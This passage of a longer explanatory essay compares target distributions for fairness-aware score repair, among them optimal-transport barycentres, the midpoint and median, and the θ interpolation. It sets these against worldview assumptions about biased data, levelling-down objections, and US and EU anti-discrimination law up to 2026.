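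The defence depends entirely on group size. If the protected group is the majority, as women often are, the same argument supports S's distribution. The best linear target also changes abruptly when the groups are nearly equal in size. If S grew from 499 to 501 people out of 1,000, the best linear target would switch from T's distribution to S's, while the size-weighted barycentre would move by only 0.001. It would be hard to justify such a switch to the people whose scores changed.

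Researchers use both costs. *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) lists a classification method that uses the linear cost, and regression and data-repair methods that use the squared cost. A regulator who doesn't know whether the vendor will make yes-or-no decisions or set prices has no obvious reason to prefer either cost.

### Equal weights and the median

The size-weighted barycentre changes the scores of S nine times as much as those of T. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) uses equal weights instead, because the midpoint damages both groups' data equally. In the example, equal weights move every score by 0.25, and the mean squared change is almost three times that of the size-weighted barycentre.

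However, damaging both groups' data equally doesn't mean harming the people in them equally. The midpoint distribution runs from 0.25 to 0.75, so a lender with a cut-off at 0.5 would accept half of each group. The same lender would accept 90% of each group under the size-weighted barycentre, so both groups would do worse under the midpoint, including the one whose scores the midpoint raises.

Langbridge and colleagues also calculate a separate midpoint for each value of a chosen unprotected attribute. If that attribute is education, they equalise the data of white and non-white people with degrees, and do the same separately for people without degrees. This requires smaller changes, but it leaves any disparity that arises because fewer people in one group have degrees.

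The median distribution in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* uses linear cost but counts every group equally, regardless of size. At each rank, the target score is the median of the groups' scores at that rank. If three groups have scores of 400, 500 and 720 at some rank, the median is 500, while an equal-weight barycentre would give 540. If the lowest score fell from 400 to 280, the barycentre would fall to 500 but the median would stay the same. Using the median therefore limits one extreme group's effect on the target, but the target also does not reflect how far behind that group is.

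With only two groups, any score between the two groups' scores has the same total distance from them, so minimising total distance does not determine a single score. The SAT example uses the midpoint, the usual convention for the median of two numbers. A man with 500 and a woman with 750, both two standard deviations above their group's average, each get 625. This matches the equal-weight barycentre, but the midpoint here comes from convention rather than from minimising total distance.

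*Certifying and removing disparate impact* also anticipated θ. Its "geometric repair" moves each score a chosen fraction of the way to the median distribution and preserves order. The 2014 paper had also suggested splitting the population by every combination of protected attributes, although Zehlike and colleagues name the treatment of overlapping groups as an advantage of their own method. A clearer difference is that geometric repair handles each feature separately. After repair, incomes and savings could each have the same distribution in both groups, but if high incomes went with high savings in only one group, a classifier could use that pattern to tell the groups apart. Using a barycentre of the joint distributions of incomes and savings removes this difference between the groups.

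### Targets from training or from experts

With a learned representation, nobody chooses the target distribution directly. Zemel, Dwork and Pitassi, who had co-written the 2012 individual-fairness paper, proposed this approach with two colleagues in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Their method describes each person by the probabilities of belonging to a set of prototypes, and brings the two groups' average probabilities closer together. Xu and Strohmer describe the goal of such methods as preserving as much information as possible while making the data independent of group membership.

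In the earlier loan example, the program might have one prototype for low credit and one for high credit. Parity requires the same share of each group to map to high credit, but that share can be any size. Training finds the share that best balances parity, accuracy and the loss of information, and the designer decides how much weight each gets. Because the target is a by-product of those weights, it is harder for anyone outside the project to question.

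The choice of disparity measure can also determine the target. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a method that reduces disparity by altering one group's data while leaving the classifier unchanged. On standard income data, different measures of disparity produced different distributions for the altered group. The paper also warns against random alterations in lending, since a rejected applicant can apply again. The same concern applies to the 2012 mapping. If a low-credit member of S has an 89% chance of the better offer and gets a fresh draw each time, two attempts raise the chance to almost 99%.

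Zhou suggested using the training distribution of an existing model as the target. If the training data represent the whole population, this target also keeps the number of people above any cut-off the same. In the example, 45% of all applicants have raw scores above 0.75. With the whole population's distribution as the target, 45% of each group passes that cut-off, so a bank could keep both its cut-off and its volume of lending. The share passing is 50% under T's distribution and 40% under the barycentre.

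The population's distribution has a squared cost of 0.03, the highest of the three. Its lower half is thin and comes from S, and filling it means moving some members of T down a long way. If the lender trained its model only on T, the training distribution is T's distribution.

Hu and colleagues let experts choose a family of distributions, such as bell curves for university grades. Their procedure calculates the barycentre, finds the member of the family closest to it, and maps everyone onto that distribution. They prove that the added squared error is at most twice the sum of the squared error from mapping everyone to the barycentre and the squared distance from the barycentre to the nearest permitted distribution. The average score changes by no more than the unsquared distance. If the nearest permitted wage distribution is €1,000 from the barycentre, the wage bill of an employer with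 1,000 staff could change by up to €1 million.

They tested whether a prescribed target distribution protects groups that the program can't identify. In one test, they equalised risk scores from the COMPAS data between middle-aged defendants and all others, then checked the scores of older defendants, whom the program hadn't treated as a separate group. The gap between older defendants' scores and everyone's was 0.111 before correction, 0.116 with the barycentre as the target and 0.045 with a bell curve. These figures varied a great deal over ten runs.

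A test on American census data gave steadier results. The program predicted public health coverage and equalised its predictions between people earning below and above $45,000. For people earning less than $15,000, whom the program couldn't identify, the gap fell from 0.328 to 0.213 with the barycentre and to 0.120 with a prescribed shape. The F1 score fell from 0.538 to 0.516 with the barycentre and to 0.513 with the prescribed shape. Between the two income groups used for equalising, the prescribed shape left a slightly larger gap than the barycentre, 0.038 against 0.016.

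Prior knowledge of the distribution's shape can also compensate for bad data. Hu and colleagues used a wage distribution fitted to California to correct predictions for Texas, after adding errors to part of the Texan training data. With errors in 75% of the data, the prescribed shape gave a squared prediction error of 4.76, compared with 5.70 for the barycentre. With clean data, the prescribed shape did slightly worse than the barycentre.

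The researchers picked the shapes themselves in these tests, so the results don't show how well real experts would choose. Like any change of target that preserves order, a new shape also can't help a hidden group compete for a fixed number of places.

### How the algorithm performed

Zehlike and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in six equal groups, one for each combination of two genders and three ethnicities. Three of the groups had lower scores. They measured the quality of each new ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the raw scores of the people selected and gives more weight to those at the top. Rank 1 gets full weight, rank 3 gets half and rank 1,000 gets about a tenth. A perfect result means the ranking is as good as one by raw score.

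The loss of quality, measured by the raw scores, was at most 3.9% at θ = 0.5 and 10.1% at θ = 1. If those scores underrate some groups, part of the measured loss comes from correcting that error.

The researchers measured fairness by dividing a group's share of the people selected by its share of the population. Each group made up about a sixth of the population, so it needed about 13.3% of the selections to reach a ratio of 80%. The table shows how many people a vendor would have to select before each disadvantaged group reached that ratio.

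| Group | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least disadvantaged | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| In between | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Most disadvantaged | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

The last column is a poor result, because at θ = 1 every group should have the same distribution and so about a sixth of the places at any rank. The most disadvantaged group fell short of that until the vendor had selected 91% of the population. The researchers attribute the algorithm's errors partly to small group size, but that can't fully explain this shortfall, because each group had more than 16,000 members. The whole-number scores probably contributed, because everyone in a group with the same raw score gets the same fair score, and a group with few distinct scores can't closely match a smooth target. The researchers advise against using the algorithm where a vendor accepts only the first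 10 to 100 people.

They also used records of 21,792 American law students, with law school admissions test (LSAT) scores as the raw scores. Just under 6% of the students were black, and their scores were much lower on average. Ranked by raw score, black students reached the 80% ratio only at rank 21,300. At θ = 1, they reached it at rank 100, fell below it, and were above it again at ranks 400 to 600, 1,200 to 6,500, and from 7,600 onwards.

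For a class of 500, the ratio rose from less than 0.2 to about 1. If black students made up exactly 6% of applicants, they would get about 30 places instead of fewer than 6. Ranking quality fell by at most 1.2%, at rank 1,500. A small loss is expected when the minority is small, because the barycentre is then close to the majority's distribution and most scores hardly change.

These figures need some caution. The records describe people who had enrolled, while an admissions office ranks all applicants. The method also reshuffled the ranking at θ = 0, as it did with the simulated people. Only 72% of the students in its top 600 there were in the top 600 by raw score. Some of the reshuffling at θ = 1 may have the same cause.

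### Identical scores in different groups

Zehlike and colleagues' theorem concerns fairness within a group. Xu and Strohmer prove that the optimal way to achieve parity can't also satisfy a Lipschitz condition between groups unless the groups had the same distribution of scores to begin with.

Their proof needs only two people with the same raw score. In the example, the best applicant in S and the worst in T both have 0.5. The map onto the barycentre gives the applicant from S a fair score of 0.95 and the applicant from T 0.45. Because the distance between their raw scores is 0, any Lipschitz condition on raw scores requires their fair scores to be equal, whatever its constant. Moving the scores only part of the way to the barycentre also violates the condition, since the two fair scores still differ by 0.5 × θ. The proof assumes that the map covers every raw score for both groups, including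 scores that nobody in a group has yet, but a lender that expects new applicants needs such a map anyway.

Xu and Strohmer show that adding random noise with an average of zero leaves the two applicants' expected scores as far apart as before.

Xu and Strohmer describe the conflict as between two kinds of similarity. People are similar in absolute terms if they have the same score, and similar in relative terms if they have the same rank within their own group. The barycentre treats people alike if they are similar in relative terms. Xu and Strohmer argue that this prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, because a vendor can't deliberately pick the weaker members of a group without losing utility. This argument works against a careless vendor, but a malicious one may accept the loss.

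A looser condition can be compatible with parity. It requires that people whose raw scores are less than ε apart get fair scores less than δ apart, so it can allow different fair scores for people with identical raw scores. Let L be the largest change in anyone's score at θ = 1. Xu and Strohmer prove that the condition holds if θ · L is at most (δ − ε)/2, since each score moves by at most θ · L and the gap between two scores therefore grows by at most 2θ · L.

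For the midpoint, L is 0.25, so the bound requires δ to exceed ε by 0.5 for full parity, which is exactly the difference needed. For the size-weighted barycentre, L is 0.45 and the bound requires a difference of 0.9, but 0.5 is enough because members of S gain 0.45 and members of T lose only 0.05. With a small minority, the bound can therefore rule out values of θ that would meet the condition.

Xu and Strohmer applied their formula to predicted grades for 20,454 law students, with white and non-white students as the groups. For a linear model, they estimated L at 0.959. If two students' features are ε apart, their final predictions are guaranteed to differ by at most 0.1265ε + 1.918θ. For students with nearly identical features, the second term dominates, so at θ = 1 the guarantee still permits a large difference. The estimate of L is itself an upper bound based on the most extreme prediction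 in the data, and actual differences may be much smaller. The experiments can't establish which tolerance would be fair.

### Repair methods of 2025 and 2026

The most recent methods mostly accept the barycentre as the target and make it easier to use. A transport map calculated from a list of applicants covers only the people on that list. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the map to new applicants without solving the transport problem again. Their extension preserves cyclical monotonicity, which generalises order preservation to data with many features. They tested it on simulated data and German credit records.

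De-Diego and colleagues repair the features before classification, so they need a reason to think that the barycentre also suits classifiers. They rely on a theorem from del Barrio and colleagues (2018) that bounds the extra classification error by a constant times a measure of the transport distance between the groups and the barycentre. This is only an upper bound, so another target might cause fewer errors.

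*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares two kinds of repair on five datasets, including COMPAS and law school records. The first moves only the features to a barycentre, and the second moves the features and recorded outcomes together. In lending, the second would also change the record of who repaid. That makes sense if past decisions distorted the record, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy, but if the record is accurate, it trains the model on false outcomes.

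Using a barycentre as the target still requires a choice of weights. Montesuma (2026) notes in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* that most methods calculate the barycentre for one fixed set of weights, usually equal ones, and have to start again for any other set. Montesuma trained a single neural network that can produce the barycentre for any weights. With two groups, varying the weights gives every target on the path from S's distribution to T's, including the midpoint and the size-weighted barycentre. A regulator could use such a network to see how each target would affect acceptance rates before choosing one.

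## Moral and legal reasons for choosing a target

Transport costs rank target distributions by how far they move people's scores. Whether anyone should move the scores at all depends partly on how accurate they are, which no one can determine from the scores alone.

### Two assumptions about biased data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish what a decision maker would like to know about people (the construct space) from what it can measure (the observed space). A college might want applicants who persevere towards a goal, but it has only their answers to a survey. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim about how well the data reflect it rests on an assumption, and Friedler and colleagues state two such assumptions.

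Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, measured distances between people differ only slightly from the true ones. A metric built from the data is then nearly right, and measured differences between groups are real. This assumption therefore gives no reason to move anyone's score toward a target distribution.

Under the "we're all equal" assumption, the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space. Formally, the Earthmover distance between any two groups' distributions is below some small number. A large gap in the data must then come from the measurement. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that SAT verbal questions work differently for African-American students.

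The same assumption can also mean that the groups do differ today, but only because of things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, and that the decision should ignore those differences. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. But evidence about people's abilities could refute only the first reading, because the second is a moral view about what to disregard.

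They prove that if the groups are equal in this sense, a procedure that gives them nearly equal outcomes doesn't discriminate, meaning that it doesn't distort the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. The proof requires only that the groups be close together in both the construct space and the decisions, so it holds for any common target. It would even hold for a map that reversed the order of everyone in S, because the measure of distortion compares the shapes of distributions and doesn't track each person's position. If the groups aren't equal, the same procedure discriminates against the group that really performs better.

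*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses an exact version of the assumption, in which all groups are identical in the construct space. Even this version doesn't determine the groups' common distribution. In the previous section's example, the raw scores of the 100 people in S run from 0 to 0.5 and those of the 900 in T from 0.5 to 1. If the groups are equal, the whole gap of 0.5 is error, but the error could be in either group's scores or in both.

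| Error in S's scores | Error in T's scores | True distribution of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low | None | T's |
| None | 0.5 too high | S's |
| 0.25 too low | 0.25 too high | Midpoint |
| 0.45 too low | 0.05 too high | Size-weighted barycentre |

In the last row, the errors cancel across the whole population, since 100 × 0.45 = 900 × 0.05. The size-weighted barycentre is therefore the right target here if the scores are correct on average and wrong only in how the total is divided between the groups. An insurer can check the average by comparing its predictions with the claims it pays, but a college has no such way to check whether its test scores are too high for everybody.

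The true rate can also lie outside the range between the two groups' recorded rates. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* considers a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in S and 40% of those in T. The recorded rates are then 40% and 20%, while the true rate is 50%. T's record is less accurate than S's, and any target between the recorded rates would underestimate the risk for both groups.

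### What θ stands for

Zehlike and colleagues connect these assumptions to θ, the number that sets how far scores move towards the barycentre. "What you see is what you get" corresponds to θ = 0 and "we're all equal" to θ = 1. Values in between suit people who think that bias explains part of the gap. If a regulator puts that part at 60%, θ = 0.6 leaves the intended gap of 0.2, but it does so by raising S's scores by 0.27 and lowering T's by 0.03. If all the bias was in S's scores, every score in both groups ends up 0.03 too low.

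A regulator might instead choose θ = 0.6 because it believes there is a 60% chance that the whole gap is bias and a 40% chance that none of it is. That choice minimises the expected squared error in the gap, though it is certain to be wrong, since the true share is either 0 or 1. It also treats errors in both directions as equally bad. If a capable student who is refused a place loses more than a college loses by admitting a weak one, θ should be higher. If the regulator announces only the number, people cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence about bias and how much reflects a judgement about whom to protect from mistakes.

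Some views call for a θ outside the range from 0 to 1. Binns (2020) mentions in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that members of a usually under-represented group might be better qualified than everyone else once all the bias is removed. In the example, this would require a θ above 1. At θ = 1.2, the average score in S would be 0.1 higher than in T.

### Does individual fairness conflict with group fairness?

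Binns uses the two assumptions to argue that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. If differences between groups come from unjust structures, a college can require statistical parity or adjust the similarity metric. For example, if it concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, it can count an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. If the differences come from personal choices, the college can use the unadjusted metric, or a group measure such as equal calibration, which requires predicted chances to match actual frequencies in each group.

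On this view, conflict appears only when someone combines measures based on different assumptions, such as parity and an unadjusted metric. An applicant with a score of 1550 who loses a place to someone with 1500 has to dispute the 100-point adjustment and can't simply appeal to individual fairness.

This is convincing but incomplete. An unadjusted metric already reflects a view about which differences matter, but two measures based on the same assumption can still conflict. Suppose 90% of men and 80% of women repay their loans, and a bank gives every man a score of 90% and every woman a score of 80%. The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet a man and a woman with identical records get scores 10 percentage points apart. Scoring people on their records can satisfy both measures only if men and women with the same record repay equally often.

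When a gap between groups has mixed causes, Binns doesn't list a group measure that matches the adjusted metric. Suppose the SAT gap is 150 points and adversity explains 100 of them. The adjusted metric leaves a gap of 50 points, which parity would also remove, so the matching group measure would have to allow a gap of exactly 50.

A harder problem is that "unjust structures" covers two kinds of fact. In Binns's lending example, women have worse repayment records partly because bank clerks gave men more time to pay, and partly because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. Correcting the score for the clerks' leniency makes it more accurate, but correcting it for the expenses makes it less accurate. The expenses are real, and a woman who gets a loan because of the corrected score may default. People could agree that both causes are unjust and still disagree about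 whether a bank should bear the cost of the second. Binns acknowledges that how far decision makers are responsible for correcting inequality is a politically fraught question, and it can't be settled by making assumptions about the data.

### Raising one group or lowering another

If a decision maker has to equalise outcomes, the target affects who gains and who loses. Suppose the lender in the example accepts everyone who scores above 0.5. Without correction, it accepts all 900 people in T and nobody in S.

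| Target | Accepted from S | Accepted from T | People who gain | People who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S's distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Size-weighted barycentre | 90 | 810 | 90 | 90 |
| T's distribution | 100 | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The first row is a case of levelling down. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?* (1991), used such cases against the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, taking something from the better-off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains. Blinding everyone who can see would remove an inequality between them and the blind, but most people deny that this would be better in any way. Parfit contrasted the view that inequality is bad in itself with another, that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This second view gives no reason to prefer the first row.

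Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many methods reach parity by making a system work worse for the groups it served best, and they propose minimum standards for every group instead. For example, a lender might have to accept at least 80% of each group. It would raise the number accepted from S to 80 and leave T unchanged, so the two groups would not need a common target.

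Everybody in both groups also scores 0.05 higher under T's distribution than under the size-weighted barycentre. If higher scores benefit the people who get them, and someone else can bear the burden, the applicants have no reason to prefer the barycentre.

Those conditions often fail. If the lender has money for only 900 loans, it accepts the top 90% of each group under every continuous target, and 90 people in T lose their loans. Levelling up is impossible when the number of places is fixed. In insurance, where low scores are good, levelling up means charging everyone according to the women's distribution. This cost the insurer €100,000 in the earlier example. A higher credit score can also harm a borrower by getting them a loan they can't afford. And if T's scores are too high because of expensive coaching, lowering them corrects an error, which is easier to defend than taking away something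 people were entitled to.

Zehlike and colleagues favour the barycentre partly because it doesn't impose the majority's distribution on everyone else. This reason seems weak when scores measure only how much of something a person has, since members of S have little cause to resent higher scores. It is stronger when the target describes a way of life. In the earlier example of talented engineers in S and talented financiers in T, mapping S onto T treats finance as the normal career for talented people. But weighting the groups by size brings the barycentre close to the majority's distribution when the minority is small, so someone who cares about equal standing has more reason to weight the groups equally.

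### The decision maker's cost

Zehlike and colleagues defend the barycentre mainly because it only slightly reduces the scores' usefulness to the decision maker, which falls as scores move away from the truth. This argument fits poorly with choosing θ = 1, which assumes that the gap between the raw scores is bias. If S's scores are 0.5 too low and T's are correct, T's distribution is the true one, and moving S onto it loses no accuracy. Moving both groups to the barycentre leaves everyone 0.05 below their true score. If the loss of usefulness is measured from the raw scores, removing bias counts as a loss.

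Even an accurate measure of loss reflects what the decision maker wants, and some wants deserve no weight. In the earlier loan example, the hostile vendor lost 10 whenever a member of S saw the better offer, and reducing that loss is not a moral reason for choosing a target.

Legitimate costs matter, mainly because other people often pay them. A lender that loses money on bad loans may charge its other customers more or leave the market, which would hurt members of S too. It also seems wrong to impose a larger burden than a goal requires. So if two targets are equally good for the people classified, the cheaper one is better, and a very expensive target may be too much to ask of a private company. These reasons support using cost to choose among targets that are acceptable on other grounds, but they don't justify starting from cost and calling the cheapest result fair.

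### Aiming at a just world

Another proposal is to give people the scores they would have had in a just world. In *What Is Fairness?* (2022), Ludwig Bothmann and colleagues describe a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through factors such as income and schooling. An analyst first models what causes what, then estimates each person's score with the effects of group membership removed. This goes further than assuming that groups are equal, because it provides a procedure for finding the distribution they share.

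The analyst must still choose which just world to use. In the earlier example, where coaching alone explains T's higher scores, one way to remove the injustice is to coach everybody, which yields T's distribution. Another is to abolish coaching, which yields S's. Neither world favours one group over the other. An analyst who corrects only the data on S has chosen the world where everybody is coached, perhaps without noticing.

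Data from this world also can't always determine what outcomes would be in a better one. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, study which corrections a program can learn from real outcomes alone. Suppose half of a group repays its loans, and nothing in the data separates those who repay from those who don't. Each person may have had a 50% chance of repaying, or half may have been certain to repay and half certain to default. If people in a better world would get a second, independent chance to repay, 75% would succeed in the first case but only 50% in the second. The data aren't enough to determine which figure is right. A correction that halves everyone's chance of default gives 75% in both cases, so it avoids this problem.

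Philosophers who work on non-ideal theory, which starts from existing injustices instead of a perfect society, object to choosing any target by reference to an ideal world. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) raise this objection in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. A gap between the real world and an ideal one doesn't show what caused it, who has a duty to repair it, or what will happen if one decision maker acts as though it were already closed.

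Lending illustrates the last point. Suppose members of S would repay 90% of the time in a just world but 60% in this one. A bank that lends to 100 of them at their just-world scores should expect 40 defaults. Those 40 borrowers would have unpaid debts and damaged credit records, and the next lender would have data that count against S, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy.

The objection is weaker for decisions that help people develop, such as admission to a training course, because the decision can bring the person closer to the just-world score. Friedler and colleagues report a related idea from the economist John Roemer, who asks when in a person's life society should equalize opportunities and when people should start to answer for their own choices. On that view, a school might use a just-world target while a lender to adults might not. Binns suggests that people who believe the data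 reflect unjust structures should ask how to change those structures instead of only adjusting the model.

### The 80% rule and adjusted test scores

Zehlike and colleagues suggest choosing θ to satisfy the four-fifths (or 80%) rule without imposing full parity. In the example, an employer that hires everyone with a score above 0.5 would need a θ of about 0.82, but the required θ depends on the cut-off. At θ = 0.85, this employer hires 76.5% of S and 91.5% of T, which satisfies the rule. With a cut-off of 0.75, it would hire 26.5% of S and 41.5% of T, and would fail the rule because S's rate would be only 64% of T's.

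An American employer that fails the 80% rule hasn't necessarily broken the law, since it can still defend its test as related to the job. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That rules out group-specific maps between these groups for every target and every θ above 0, even if the employer uses them to meet the 80% rule.

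### Automatic preference in European law

EU law permits more preference but does not allow it to be automatic. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice considered a Bremen rule that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The court ruled that absolute and unconditional priority went beyond promoting equal opportunities. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because a man could still get the post if reasons specific to him tilted the balance in his favour, and the employer had to assess every candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified candidates of the other sex.

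These cases concern sex discrimination at work, but they suggest two problems for score maps. The first is whether the candidates are equally qualified. Under the size-weighted barycentre, a woman in S with a raw score of 0.3 gets 0.75 and overtakes a man in T whose score falls from 0.7 to 0.65. If the raw scores are accurate, this looks like the preference the court rejected in *Abrahamsson*. If they are biased, the employer can argue that the fair scores are the true measure of qualification, but it would need evidence, and assuming that all groups are equal probably wouldn't be enough.

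The second problem is that a map followed by a fixed cut-off cannot take account of reasons specific to one person. Binns points out that any model violates what German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case, because it treats everyone with the same features alike. A fair score would be safer as one piece of evidence for a human assessor who can depart from it.

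The EU ban on pricing insurance by gender raises a similar difficulty. In the earlier example with equal numbers of men and women, mapping both groups onto the middle distribution adds €100 to each woman's premium and takes €100 off each man's. If a woman and a man both have expected claims of €500, she would pay €600 and he would pay €400. The groups pay the same on average, but these two people pay different amounts only because of their sex, so the map probably violates the ban it was meant to satisfy.

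### American law after SFFA v. Harvard

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about the effect of race on their life, if they treat it as evidence about that person. A map that adds points to the score of everyone in a racial group relies on group membership instead. Choosing T's distribution as the target would mean that nobody in T loses points, but it wouldn't avoid this problem, because places are limited and some members of T would still lose theirs.

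A university could instead define the groups by family income or access to coaching, but the federal government now regards even neutral measures with suspicion if their purpose is racial. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral measure adopted to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that is "balanced down". On that reading, Zhou's method could be unlawful because of its aim, even though it equalises two groups without knowing which group any individual belongs to.

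The opinion deals mainly with disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps the doctrine but confines it to practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would have to show that a specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The employer would need only a reasonable business purpose, and tests such as the SAT would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. This comes close to making "what you see is what you get" a legal presumption, although a test can be related to a job and still underrate one group.

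The lawyers support their argument with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The ruling complicates Zehlike and colleagues' advice to check how groups perform before setting θ, because an employer that looks at the results by race and then changes the scores would be doing much the same as New Haven.

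Federal enforcement of disparate-impact doctrine had shrunk a great deal by late 2026. The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. The Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of the hiring guidelines that contain the 80% rule. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

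None of this repeals the 1991 statute. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule, due to take effect in July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). A former bureau official said in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* that courts might well reject this reading. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) also cites state laws, including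 new regulations in New Jersey that cover lending.

A company that advertises credit cards in New Jersey could therefore still be liable for unequal effects under state law, while the federal ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex remains in force. A group-specific map would reduce the unequal effects by treating people differently by group. It is safer to improve the raw score for everybody, for instance by dropping a question that works differently for one group, since this changes no one's score on the basis of their group.
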